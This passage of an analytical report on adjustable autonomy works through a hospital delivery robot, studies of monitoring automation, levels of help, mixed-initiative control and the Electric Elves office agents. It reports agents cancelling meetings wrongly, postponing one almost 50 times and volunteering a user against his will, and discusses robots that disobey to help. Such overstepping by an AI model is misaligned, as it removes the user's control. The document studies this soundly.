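4. She never interferes with a delivery that would have succeeded.
5. Intervening costs nothing beyond the cost of monitoring.

The last two are doubtful on a busy ward. She would intervene in 24% of errands (0.3 × 0.8), so if each intervention reduced her payoff by 5, monitoring would be worth 2.28 to her instead of 3.48. If she also interrupted one good delivery in ten and spoiled half of those, q would fall to 0.881 and the value of monitoring to about 1.2, even if the needless interruptions took no effort.

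Dropping the third assumption lets the formula account for monitoring's influence on reliability. Suppose a porter's reliability rises from 0.7 to 0.85 when someone checks his work. With the same d and r, q becomes 0.958. If he resents the checks and his reliability falls to 0.6, q is 0.888, still well above 0.7, because the checks correct more failures than his resentment adds. But if dr were only 0.3, checked deliveries would succeed less often than unchecked ones if resentment lowered his reliability below about 0.57.

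### Choosing among trust, monitoring and incentives

Monitoring can also provide information for later delegations. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how software agents can start cooperating when they know little about each other. Without interactions an agent gets no evidence, and without evidence it may consider any interaction too risky. Their delegator has five options:

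- delegate on general trust alone;
- pay to observe how much effort the delegatee makes, and reward it for that effort;
- leave the effort unobserved and reward the result;
- reward the result, but count the delegatee's expected gain or loss of reputation as part of the reward;
- not delegate.

For each possible delegatee, the delegator computes the best contract under each strategy. It then proposes the contract with the highest expected utility, unless not delegating is at least as good.

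Under a contract that rewards results, the delegatee must do at least as well by making the desired effort as by making any other, and at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. In one simulation, high effort costs the delegatee 2, low effort costs 1, and refusing is initially worth 1. If high effort succeeds 90% of the time and low effort 60%, a payment of 3.33 for success and nothing for failure just satisfies both conditions. The delegatee then expects 3 − 2 = 1 from high effort, 2 − 1 = 1 from low effort and 1 from refusing. The delegator pays 3 on average. If it observed the effort instead, it would still have to pay 3, plus a monitoring cost of 2.

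On these figures, monitoring is wasteful for a delegator who already knows both success rates. A new delegator doesn't know them, so Burnett and colleagues have it estimate how much one more good or bad observation could improve its next decision, and monitor only if that improvement exceeds the cost of monitoring. Their estimate uses the larger of the two resulting expected utilities without weighting them by their probabilities, so it can overstate the value of monitoring.

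The model was tested with 40 delegators and 500 delegatees in temporary groups of ten that broke up after five rounds. Agents left at random and new ones replaced them. Over 500 rounds, delegators that relied on general trust gained about 1.8 per interaction. Those that could reward results but never monitor gained about 0, because they had no way to learn how success depended on effort. Adding monitoring raised the gain to about 2.4 by the end, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. Most delegators monitored at first. Fewer did so later, but some monitoring continued because strangers kept arriving.

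The stakes in this simulation were low, since the delegator gained 12 from success and lost only 1 from failure. Even after the initial payment of 3, simple delegation was worthwhile once the probability of success reached about 0.31. The agents were also programmed to respond to incentives, whereas neither payment nor reputation would influence the hospital's robot. Burnett and colleagues point out that a delegatee with no competitors has nothing to lose from a worse reputation. The hospital could instead give its supplier incentives, by monitoring closely after installation and later paying for each punctual delivery.

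### How well people monitor automation

In practice, d depends on what the robot leaves the nurse to do, although we have treated it as fixed so far. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on how machines show people what they are doing, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

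The main quantitative evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more at a given stage of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and makes it worse when the automation fails.

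The meta-analysis used rank correlations to measure how performance and situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the system is doing, change with the degree of automation. The correlation is +1 if the measure always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after people had to take the task back from failed automation (nine experiments), and −0.29 for situation awareness (eleven experiments). The last two averages are modest and the individual results varied, with two experiments finding better situation awareness under more automation.

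The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only helped people assess a situation with automation that also selected an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is uncertain because apparently only two of the experiments measured performance after a failure. Still, people who choose the actions themselves plausibly maintain a better understanding of the situation.

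The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so it is unclear whether trained professionals would do better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Performance after a fault did not get significantly worse with more automation, and situation awareness, as the study measured it, improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

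Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve did not close, but the computer support kept working, and such support may well help operators deal with a broken valve. They add that the study did not measure routine performance, that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted trend.

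The objection about the valve is convincing, and it separates two situations that a hospital also faces. If a lift breaks down, a capable robot may notice before the nurse does and help her respond. If the robot's own map is wrong, it may report that all is well, and she has to find the error without its help. The nuclear study concerns the first situation and the lumberjack effect the second. Jamieson and Skraaning also have a more general doubt. In an exchange with another researcher, David Kaber, they regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable and question whether experimental data can predict performance in them. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect extends to complex work settings.

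Later laboratory evidence supports the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had participants manage simulated air traffic with automation that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict, participants with less automation resolved it faster. However, in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings from earlier driving studies, some of which found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on.

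### When detection falls as autonomy rises

Open delegation can also lower d, however attentive the nurse is, because it removes the plan against which she could check the robot's progress. If she prescribes the north lift and the robot passes it, she can see at once that something is wrong, but if the robot may take any route, a sensible detour and the start of a serious navigation error look the same on her screen.

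The following figures are hypothetical, because rank correlations give the direction of an effect but not the size of d. In them, each increase in autonomy makes the robot more likely to succeed on its own, perhaps because it can use local knowledge, and makes the nurse less likely to catch a failure. The value of r stays at 0.9.

| Robot's autonomy | p | d | Chance of reaching the goal | Value before monitoring costs | Most worth paying for monitoring |
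|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.916 | 7.48 | 3.48 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.872 | 6.16 | 2.16 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 7.27 | 0.27 |
| Very high | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 8.57 | 0.07 |

Moving from low to medium autonomy raises the robot's own success rate but lowers the combined success rate of robot and nurse. At p = 0.8, the nurse would have to catch at least 64% of failures to match the original combined rate of 0.916, but she catches 40%. The combined rate recovers only when the robot rarely needs rescuing. If p exceeds 0.916, the combined rate stays above its original value however few failures the nurse catches.

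A hospital that tested its monitoring at low autonomy and assumed that d would stay at 0.8 would expect 5.6% of errands to fail at medium autonomy, but 12.8% would. If the nurse also became slower to take over, as the participants with more automation did in the air traffic experiment, and r fell from 0.9 to 0.6, 15.2% would fail.

A delegator who wants to widen a machine's autonomy therefore has to estimate p and d again at the new level. She can also try to keep d from falling, for example with a label scanner in the cabinet. The scanner doesn't lose concentration after a hundred correct deliveries, although it will miss any error it can't read from a label. When a failure would be serious, the meta-analysis supports keeping a person involved in choosing the action, because supervisors coped worst with failures when they had only watched the automation choose.

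## Who may change the level, and how a machine adjusts its own autonomy

In the examples so far, the nurse has made every change to the robot's autonomy. But the robot often has the first evidence that her instructions no longer suit the situation, because it reaches the pharmacy shelf before she hears anything about it. Falcone and Castelfranchi argued in 2001 that adjustment is bilateral, meaning that the delegatee can also change the delegation it received. It can increase or reduce its own autonomy, and can do so in one dimension without changing the others. For example, the robot might take over the choice of lift and, on the same errand, hand back the checking of the delivery.

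### Disagreement about trust

In this theory, a delegator adjusts autonomy because of a crisis of trust, and a delegatee does so because it disagrees with the delegator's level of trust. The delegatee may have more or less confidence than the delegator, either in itself or in the circumstances. For example, a robot that detects dirt on its label scanner should have less confidence in its own checking than the nurse has, and a robot that has just been told of a broken lift should have less confidence in the circumstances.

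In the earlier example, the nurse was unsure about letting the robot choose the route because she didn't know whether its map was current. The robot can look up the map's version. It has a reason to ask to choose the route if the map is current, and to decline, even when she offers, if the map is old. In either case, it could instead report the version and let her adjust the delegation. If they still disagreed after sharing all their evidence, one of them, possibly the robot itself, would be misjudging the robot.

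The delegated task may also be a poor choice. In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a delegator's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, so the requested action may be impossible, useless or dangerous for the delegator's other goals. There may also be a better way to meet the delegator's needs. The delegatee can propose a different action or carry one out directly.

Proposing a change requires much less authority than making it. The 2001 article uses the term "meta-autonomy" for the freedom to start or reopen negotiation. A robot that may question every instruction but must follow the nurse's answer would have a lot of meta-autonomy and very little discretion.

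A hospital can also let the robot give up decisions at any time but require a nurse's agreement before it takes on new ones. Under this rule, if the robot hands back the choice of a substitute at 13:58 while the nurse is with another patient, nobody makes the choice. The robot should therefore stay responsible for finding someone to decide until a person accepts the decision. When it should start looking has to be calculated separately.

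### Levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify a delegatee's help by comparing the task it adopts with the task the delegator gave it. Their 1999 paper defines five levels: literal help, overhelp, critical help, critical overhelp and hyper-critical help. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) also lists sub-help and critical sub-help, in which the delegatee achieves only part of what the delegator asked for.

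Six of the seven levels depend on how much of the requested result the delegatee achieves and whether it changes the plan. In the table, the nurse has asked the robot to fetch a box of painkillers from the main pharmacy by 14:00.

| | Part of the result | The whole result | More than the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | Sub-help: the main pharmacy has only one strip of tablets left, and the robot brings it | Literal help: the robot brings the box from the main pharmacy | Overhelp: the robot brings the box and adds saline for the same treatment |
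| Changed plan | Critical sub-help: the robot gets one strip from the next ward | Critical help: the robot fetches the box from a smaller store | Critical overhelp: the robot fetches the box from the smaller store and adds the saline |

The remaining level, hyper-critical help, serves a goal or interest that the delegator had not taken into account. The delegatee neither carries out the requested plan nor fully achieves the requested result. For example, if the manufacturer recalls the painkiller at 13:40, a robot that leaves the box on the shelf and alerts the nurse protects her patient without completing her errand.

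The level of help depends on the wording of the request as well as on what the robot does. Fetching the painkillers from the smaller store is critical help only because the nurse named the main pharmacy. If she had said, "Get the painkillers to the ward by 14:00", she would have left the choice of store open, and the same action would be literal help. A delegator who wants this kind of initiative can therefore leave such choices open in the request, rather than rely on the robot to depart from the instructions.

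A machine that gives sub-help normally needs to tell the user that it has done only part of the task. If the robot leaves a single strip of tablets in the cabinet and reports the errand as complete, the nurse may not look for more until the evening dose.

### Conflicts between well-meaning partners

A collaborative conflict arises when a delegatee tries to help the delegator more, or more deeply, than she asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish this from misunderstandings and from conflicts over the delegatee's own goals. They expect most collaborative conflicts to end quickly, because the delegatee means well and the delegator usually expects some initiative. A conflict can be serious if the initiative endangers the delegator's goals or exceeds the delegatee's role.

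Poor coordination can put the nurse's goals at risk. A robot that knows only part of her plan may interfere with the rest while helping with that part. Suppose she has already asked a colleague to bring saline. The robot's extra saline then wastes space in its cargo box and perhaps several minutes at the pharmacy. If the robot also takes the next ward's last strip of painkillers, a patient there may have to wait for a dose.

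The nurse and the robot may also disagree about what an action will achieve. If the tablets are out of stock, the robot might bring the same drug as a syrup, expecting it to work as well, but the nurse may know that this patient can't take the syrup.

Finally, the robot may be right about both the plan and the result but lack entitlement. Falcone and Castelfranchi define a delegatee as entitled to do something when it is common knowledge between the two parties that the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. A nurse who has agreed that the robot may change lifts has entitled it to do that, but not to take a controlled drug from another ward's cupboard, which she may have no authority to permit. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that serious conflicts are especially likely in organisations and between different roles, which describes a hospital.

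Better information would have prevented the duplicate saline and the unsuitable syrup, but the robot would still have had no right to open the cupboard.

### Adaptable, adaptive and mixed-initiative adjustment

In adaptable automation, only the human can change the machine's level of autonomy. In adaptive automation, the machine changes it. In a mixed-initiative system, either can change it.

Adaptable automation relies on the person to notice that a change is needed and to have time to make it. This may be a burden, but leaving decisions to people doesn't always add to their workload. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* describes an assembly task in which either the robot or the worker started the sequence of tile placements and chose the order. Workers rated their workload lower on five measures when they made these choices themselves. The study contrasts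 this result with earlier work in which the robot's initiative had clear advantages, such as faster completion.

Some users also want to decide when a machine takes over. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, participants liked that the robotic arm could move by itself when they were stuck or unwell, but did not want it to do so all the time.

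Adaptive automation needs a sign that the level of autonomy should change. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes proposals to use the frequency of an operator's commands, the number of dangerous commands, or signs of boredom, stress and drowsiness. These signs can be ambiguous. An operator who has stopped sending commands may be asleep or satisfied with the robot's progress.

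Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative system for robots in disaster response. They note that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, operators drove robots entirely by remote control because people did not trust the robots' various autonomous capabilities. In their system, a robot could be driven remotely or navigate by itself. The operator could switch between these levels at any time, and so could software that monitored how well the navigation was going. The software combined this measure with expert knowledge and simplified information about the context.

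Chiou and colleagues evaluated the system in two experiments, one with a simulated robot and one with a real robot in a realistic environment. Systems in which only the operator could switch modes did better at navigation than systems with a single mode, such as remote driving. In the simulation, the mixed-initiative system, which let the software switch as well, improved navigation further, lowered the operators' workload and improved their performance on a demanding second task, such as mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. Chiou and colleagues claim these added benefits only for the simulation. They compared the mixed-initiative system with operator switching and remote driving, so their results do not show how a system would do if only the software could switch.

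On the real robot, the software needed a better grasp of context and sometimes competed with the operator for control. A similar conflict could occur in a hospital if a nurse drove a robot slowly past a sleeping patient. If the software treated slow progress as poor driving, it would take over, she would take back the controls, and it would take over again. Letting both sides switch control doesn't determine whose decision stands. A simple rule would bar the software from repeating a switch the nurse has just reversed, except to prevent a collision.

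In earlier experiments by the same group, operators changed autonomy levels because of the context or falling performance, but they also tended to return to a level they preferred. That preference could reflect their trust in the software or a wish to stay in control, so an operator's refusal to hand over to the robot doesn't by itself show that it would do worse.

### A robot with a model of the user and of itself

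Falcone, Castelfranchi and their colleagues in Rome have built the theory into a robot architecture. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot’s Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, describe how the robot adopts a task:

1. The robot builds a profile of the user from what she says and from non-verbal signs.
2. It uses the profile to infer goals and preferences she hasn't stated.
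3. It weighs these against the request and the constraints of the situation, such as a crowded room.
4. It chooses a level of help and carries out the task.
5. It can explain why it chose that level.

Any help beyond the literal request depends on the goals the robot infers, so its self-trust must cover those inferences too. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi tested this in a simulation presented in *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction* (2021) and again in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (2022). The robot learned how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model the user. They designed the experiment to show that the robot could then keep the user's satisfaction high even as that ability progressively degraded.

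Suppose a robot's literal help always gives the user a satisfaction of 5, while its critical help gives 8 if the robot has inferred the user's wishes correctly and 0 if it has not. If the inference is correct with probability s, critical help gives an average of 8s, which is more than 5 when s exceeds 0.625. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average for a robot that always gives critical help falls from 7.2 to 4. A robot that has the current value of s switches to literal help at 0.625, so its average never falls below 5.

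This protection depends on literal help remaining safe and on the robot having an accurate value for s. A robot whose user model is getting worse may not detect this, particularly if it uses the same model to judge whether the user is satisfied. After switching to literal help, it also stops testing its inferences, so it may not detect when its skills recover. Occasionally asking the user a question would provide evidence without the risk of acting on a bad inference.

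The simulation supports the mechanism under its assumptions about what satisfies a user. The group needed real users to find out whether people appreciate a robot that departs from their request.

### The museum study

Cantucci and colleagues recruited 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, a museum in Rome, for a virtual tour guided by Nao, the robot they later used in the tower-building study. Nao first asked each visitor which artistic periods they liked and disliked, how much detail they wanted, and how crowded a room they would tolerate. It then chose works for the tour from a database of 344. To imitate a crowded gallery, the software could add visual noise to the pictures and background noise to Nao's descriptions.

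Every visitor took two tours and rated each one. For literal help, Nao chose the most relevant works from the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it could include highly relevant works from other periods and considered how crowded their virtual rooms were. The order of the tours varied between visitors.

| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
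| Satisfaction with the robot's choice (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5, positive values meaning a pleasant surprise) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Visitors liked the tour more when Nao gave critical help but were less satisfied with Nao's behaviour. Cantucci and colleagues had expected critical help to improve both ratings. They interpret the lower satisfaction as a sign of collaborative conflict.

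Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. Visitors rated their satisfaction with Nao's behaviour by saying how satisfied they were with its choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed" at the start. A tour containing only the visitor's favourite period fits those habits almost by definition, so visitors could have scored critical help lower on this question without objecting to Nao's initiative.

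Visitors rated the tour higher on average with critical help, but the advantage was significant only among those who received that help first. The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the finding independent of order. This pattern could arise if ratings generally dropped for whichever tour came second, which would widen the gap when critical help came first and hide it when critical help came second. In that case, the average advantage of 0.35 points would still be real. Alternatively, visitors who had already seen the more varied tour may have found the plain one disappointing by comparison. The study can't separate these explanations.

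Nao's help may not have been critical help at all. Critical help changes the plan but achieves the requested result, and these visitors had asked for works from a particular period. If the period was part of the requested result, Nao achieved only some of what they asked for in order to serve interests they had not mentioned, which would be closer to hyper-critical help. The classification depends on how much the period mattered to each visitor, which Nao had to guess.

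The study compared only these two ways of helping, so it provides no evidence about overhelp. The stakes were also low, since a visitor who disliked the tour lost only a little time.

### Robots that disobey to help

*The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso et al., 2026) left no need to guess what the user wanted. In four online experiments, participants chose a box for a robot avatar to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. Some robots could disobey. A "helpful" robot did so to get the participant a better outcome, while a "same-outcome" robot did so without changing the outcome. If the request is read as earning points by collecting a particular box, the same-outcome robot gave critical help and the helpful robot gave something like critical overhelp.

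After the task, participants played a trust game, a standard test of how much a player will entrust to a partner. They generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome robot. The exception was a robot that disobeyed to avoid losses but did so unreliably. Trust in the robot would matter in a hospital, where a nurse might become less careful if she expected it to catch her mistakes.

Participants' sense of control depended on which other robots they had seen. In the first two experiments, which included an obedient robot and a random one, participants felt more in control of the same-outcome robot than of the helpful one. In the last two, which left out the obedient and random robots, they felt more in control of the helpful one. A rating of control from a single experiment may therefore partly reflect which robots participants had to compare.

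Woźniak and colleagues conclude that trust was unrelated to perceived control. Their supplement, *Supplementary Materials S3*, reports 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment. Only two are significant, both for same-outcome robots (0.46 and 0.36). However, the reported p-values imply about 40 participants per experiment, too few for a correlation below about 0.31 to be significant. Eleven of the 14 correlations are positive and the average is about 0.16, so there may be a weak relationship that the experiments were too small to establish.

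Ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness, and of the sense of acting jointly with it, formed two clusters. An average can hide such a split. A hospital that introduced a helpfully disobedient robot because nurses liked it on average might find that a sizeable group of them did not see it as cooperative.

These experiments do not isolate overhelp, since the helpful robot ignored the participant's choice of box instead of collecting it and then doing more. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 tower-building study, where unrequested moves increased delegation to an agreeable robot only if it was competent. Overhelp therefore seems welcome when it works and clearly benefits the user. None of the studies tested overhelp where an extra action could disrupt other people's work.

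A machine that departs from its plan can protect trust by explaining why. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) gave 82 participants a virtual military mission with a robot partner. The participants had learned how the robot was expected to reach its goal, but during the mission it left the planned path. Trust fell without an explanation and stayed stable when the robot gave regular updates with its reasons. The updates did not increase the workload that participants reported. Whether the mission went better or worse than planned affected trust about equally with and without the updates, so explaining the departure did not offset the effect of a bad result.

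A machine's initiative can also weaken people's sense of responsibility, even if they trust the machine. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary of Woźniak's research, describes a 2024 study in which people remotely operated a real humanoid robot. More autonomous assistance made them more efficient, but they felt less responsible for the outcome. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports that in earlier work on assistive robots, more assistance similarly improved success but reduced users' sense of control. If a hospital holds the nurse responsible for the delivery, a robot that widens its own autonomy may leave her accountable for decisions she no longer feels she made.

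### When an inferred wish is not permission

A robot that has inferred the nurse's wish can act on it at once or ask her first. Let s again be the probability that the inference is correct. Acting on it gains b compared with literal help if it is correct and loses c if it is wrong, and asking costs k. If the nurse answers in time and stops every mistaken action, the two options are worth:

- acting at once: s · b − (1 − s) · c
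- asking first: s · b − k

Asking is therefore better than acting whenever k < (1 − s) · c. With s = 0.95 and k = 1, the robot should bring the extra saline without asking if an unwanted bag causes a loss of 5, because the expected loss from a mistake is only 0.25. It should ask before substituting a drug if a wrong one causes a loss of 100, because the expected loss is then 5. The gain b does not appear in the comparison, so even a large benefit to the nurse is not a reason to skip the question unless waiting for the answer would reduce that benefit.

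The decision is harder when the nurse can't answer. If the right substitute is worth 10 more than returning empty-handed, and a wrong one is still 100 worse, acting has a positive expected value when s exceeds about 0.91. A robot that estimates its own reliability at 0.95 would act. But its estimate of s may be wrong for the same reason as its inference, for example if it has no record of the patient's allergies. If the true value is 0.85, the expected value of acting is 8.5 − 15 = −6.5.

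Permission provides more than even a correct inference does. The nurse may want the substitute but have no authority to allow it, since the rule is the hospital's. Entitlement, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, also requires common knowledge. A nurse who has agreed that the robot may bring a substitute can plan around one, but if the robot has only inferred her wish, she may not expect a substitute and may send a colleague to find the original drug.

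The hospital can solve much of this problem by giving permission in advance, as with the earlier policy on the ward's approved list. The robot would still act without the nurse's answer, but people with the authority to allow this would have done so beforehand.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) suggests that users also feel differently about a household robot's autonomy when they have set it up themselves. Participants rated how much they would feel in charge of robots at four levels of autonomy. They expected to largely keep this feeling with a robot they had programmed, even though it acted autonomously. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized user control.

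## Deciding when to transfer a decision between human and machine

Decision theory treats the transfer of a decision as a trade-off between a better decision that may come late and a worse one that is available now. For example, if a robot hands the choice of a substitute drug back to a busy nurse, someone still has to choose before the delay harms the patient.

The simplest approach is a one-shot rule based on expected utility, as in the earlier comparisons between nurse and robot. The machine asks the human to decide when the human's decision would be better than its own by more than the utility lost by asking. If the nurse's choice of a substitute is worth 10, the robot's choice from the ward's approved list is worth 6, and interrupting her reduces utility by 1, the robot should ask.

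This rule assumes that the human answers promptly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) criticizes LookOut, a 1999 calendar assistant that could act, refrain from acting or ask its user, because its model did not account for a user who failed to reply. A late reply matters most when the rest of the team cannot start until someone has decided.

### How an office assistant failed

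Scerri and his colleagues learned this from Electric Elves, a system of software agents that helped their research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute coordinate its work. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could delay meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could normally judge this better than Friday could, but wasn't always at a desk. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device.

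The first version of Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and one for when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. Performance improved, but round-the-clock use produced some dramatic failures:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
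- Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

If the person did not respond within the time limit, the decision returned to the machine, which was often poorly equipped to make it. The limit was also the same for every meeting, although wrongly cancelling some meetings could do far more harm than wrongly cancelling others.

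### Strategies with more than one step

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions. Some actions transfer decision authority to a person or a machine, sometimes for a limited time. Others, written D, change the team's arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, then authority passes to the agent. In HDA, the agent asks the human, then postpones the deadline, and decides itself if it still has no reply. A strategy ends as soon as whoever has authority makes the decision.

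The value of a strategy depends on the quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, Q_H(t) and Q_M(t); the probability density P(t) of a reply at time t; the cost W(t) of having waited until t; and the price and length of any postponement. If the human has the decision until time T and the machine then takes it, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] · [Q_M(T) − W(T)].

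The first term covers replies that arrive before T. The second is the probability that no reply arrives before T, multiplied by the value of the machine's decision at that point. Longer strategies add a similar term for each step.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot finds the shelf empty and asks the nurse to choose a substitute. Her decision is worth 10 and the robot's is worth 6, as before, but we now ignore the small loss from interrupting her. She replies at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute, so she takes ten minutes on average. A delay of t minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.02t².

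At time t, waiting one more moment brings a reply at a rate of 0.1 a minute, and a reply improves the decision by 4. Meanwhile the waiting cost rises at 0.04t a minute. The robot should therefore take the decision back when

0.1 × 4 = 0.04t,

which is at ten minutes. On these figures, the hospital's earlier policy of letting the robot use the approved list after ten minutes without an answer has exactly the right time limit.

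With these numbers, the expected utility simplifies to EU(T) = 6 + 0.4T · e^(−0.1T).

| Robot takes the decision back after | Chance that the nurse decides | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 0% | 6.00 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 7.21 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 7.47 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 7.08 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 6.60 |
| Never | 100% | 6.00 |

Waiting indefinitely for the nurse is worth no more than never asking, although her decision is much better than the robot's. Her decision is worth 10 without delay, but waiting for it reduces that by an average of 4, to 6, because the occasional very late reply reduces it so much. A designer who applied the one-shot rule to the nurse's average reply time of ten minutes would subtract only 2 and overestimate the value of asking as 8.

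The robot should give a slower nurse less time to answer. If she replied half as often, it should take the decision back after five minutes, because each minute of waiting would be less likely to bring an answer.

How the waiting cost changes over time matters as much as its size. If the cost were a constant 0.3 per minute, the expected gain of 0.4 per minute would always exceed it, and the robot should never take the decision back. If the cost were a constant 0.5 per minute, the robot should never ask. Scerri and colleagues generalize the first result, proving that if waiting costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the human.

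They also prove that a strategy should end with the machine taking the decision if, at some moment, the expected cost of leaving it with the human permanently exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and the machine's. This condition shows whether to plan a takeover but not when to carry it out. In the example, it holds as soon as the robot has started waiting, since leaving the decision with the nurse would add an expected cost of 4 + 0.4t for a gain of 4 in decision quality. The robot should still wait ten minutes, because it can give her more time and still take over later.

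Postponing the deadline can give the human more time to reply. Suppose the ward can move the patient's dose back by ten minutes, which resets the penalty for waiting to its starting rate. When the first ten minutes run out, the robot could decide at once, which is worth 6, or postpone and ask again, which is worth 7.47 minus the penalty for postponing. It should postpone if that penalty is below 1.47. If the penalty never changed, the robot would keep postponing every ten minutes until the nurse replied, much as Friday delayed the meeting almost 50 times. The penalty therefore has to rise with each postponement. In general, postponing helps most when the human replies at a moderate rate, because someone who hardly ever replies won't use the extra time and someone who replies quickly doesn't need it.

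The robot can also ask before delay starts to reduce the expected utility. If the pharmacy's stock system shows the empty shelf ten minutes before the robot gets there, the nurse has a 63% chance of answering before it arrives. The expected utility rises from 7.47 to 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 7.47 = 9.07. This holds only if her early answer is as good as a later one. Friday's users could often judge better whether they would attend a meeting as it came closer, so it was sometimes better to delay the question.

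### Electric Elves with the new model

Scerri and colleagues implemented the strategies as a Markov decision process. Its state recorded who held the decision, whether that party had replied, and the time. The possible actions were to transfer the decision, postpone or wait. The probability of a reply in each interval determined how the state changed, and the reward was the quality of the decision minus penalties for waiting and postponing. For meetings, the state also included the user's location. The model of each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time very finely. The reward function effectively forbade a fourth postponement.

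Users could constrain the planner without knowing anything about probabilities. Some forbade their agent to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act without asking in certain situations. The planner obeyed prohibitions first, then requirements, and then maximised expected utility. Combined, the users' ten constraints excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version of the model used for that test.

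Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most of them Friday made at least half of these changes by itself. The software chose the presenter for the group's research meeting in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two. The agents did not repeat any of the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

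This is good evidence that the approach was usable, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multi-step strategies, because the researchers were among the users and no group used a simpler system over the same period. The proportion of delays that Friday made by itself also doesn't show how many of those delays were right. Some users changed their behaviour too, arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

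The model's calculations show why no single strategy would have been enough. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once was worth 14.8 and asking first was worth 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both were worth 14.6. Waiting indefinitely was worth −277 in the first case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the second. The last figure is useful only for ranking the options, because the model assumes that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which greatly overstates the harm of missing a meeting.

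Multi-step strategies are not always necessary. The conditions of the presentation auctions varied so little that three lines of code, which sent a request to a person and then made the decision, closed them within a few hours of the full model's closing time. In randomly generated problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy contained more than one transfer in 70% of cases. Single handovers were usually best when waiting did very little harm. When the harm from waiting rose very quickly, the best strategy was usually a brief request to the best decision-maker followed by a takeover.

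### Continuous time, disagreement and override

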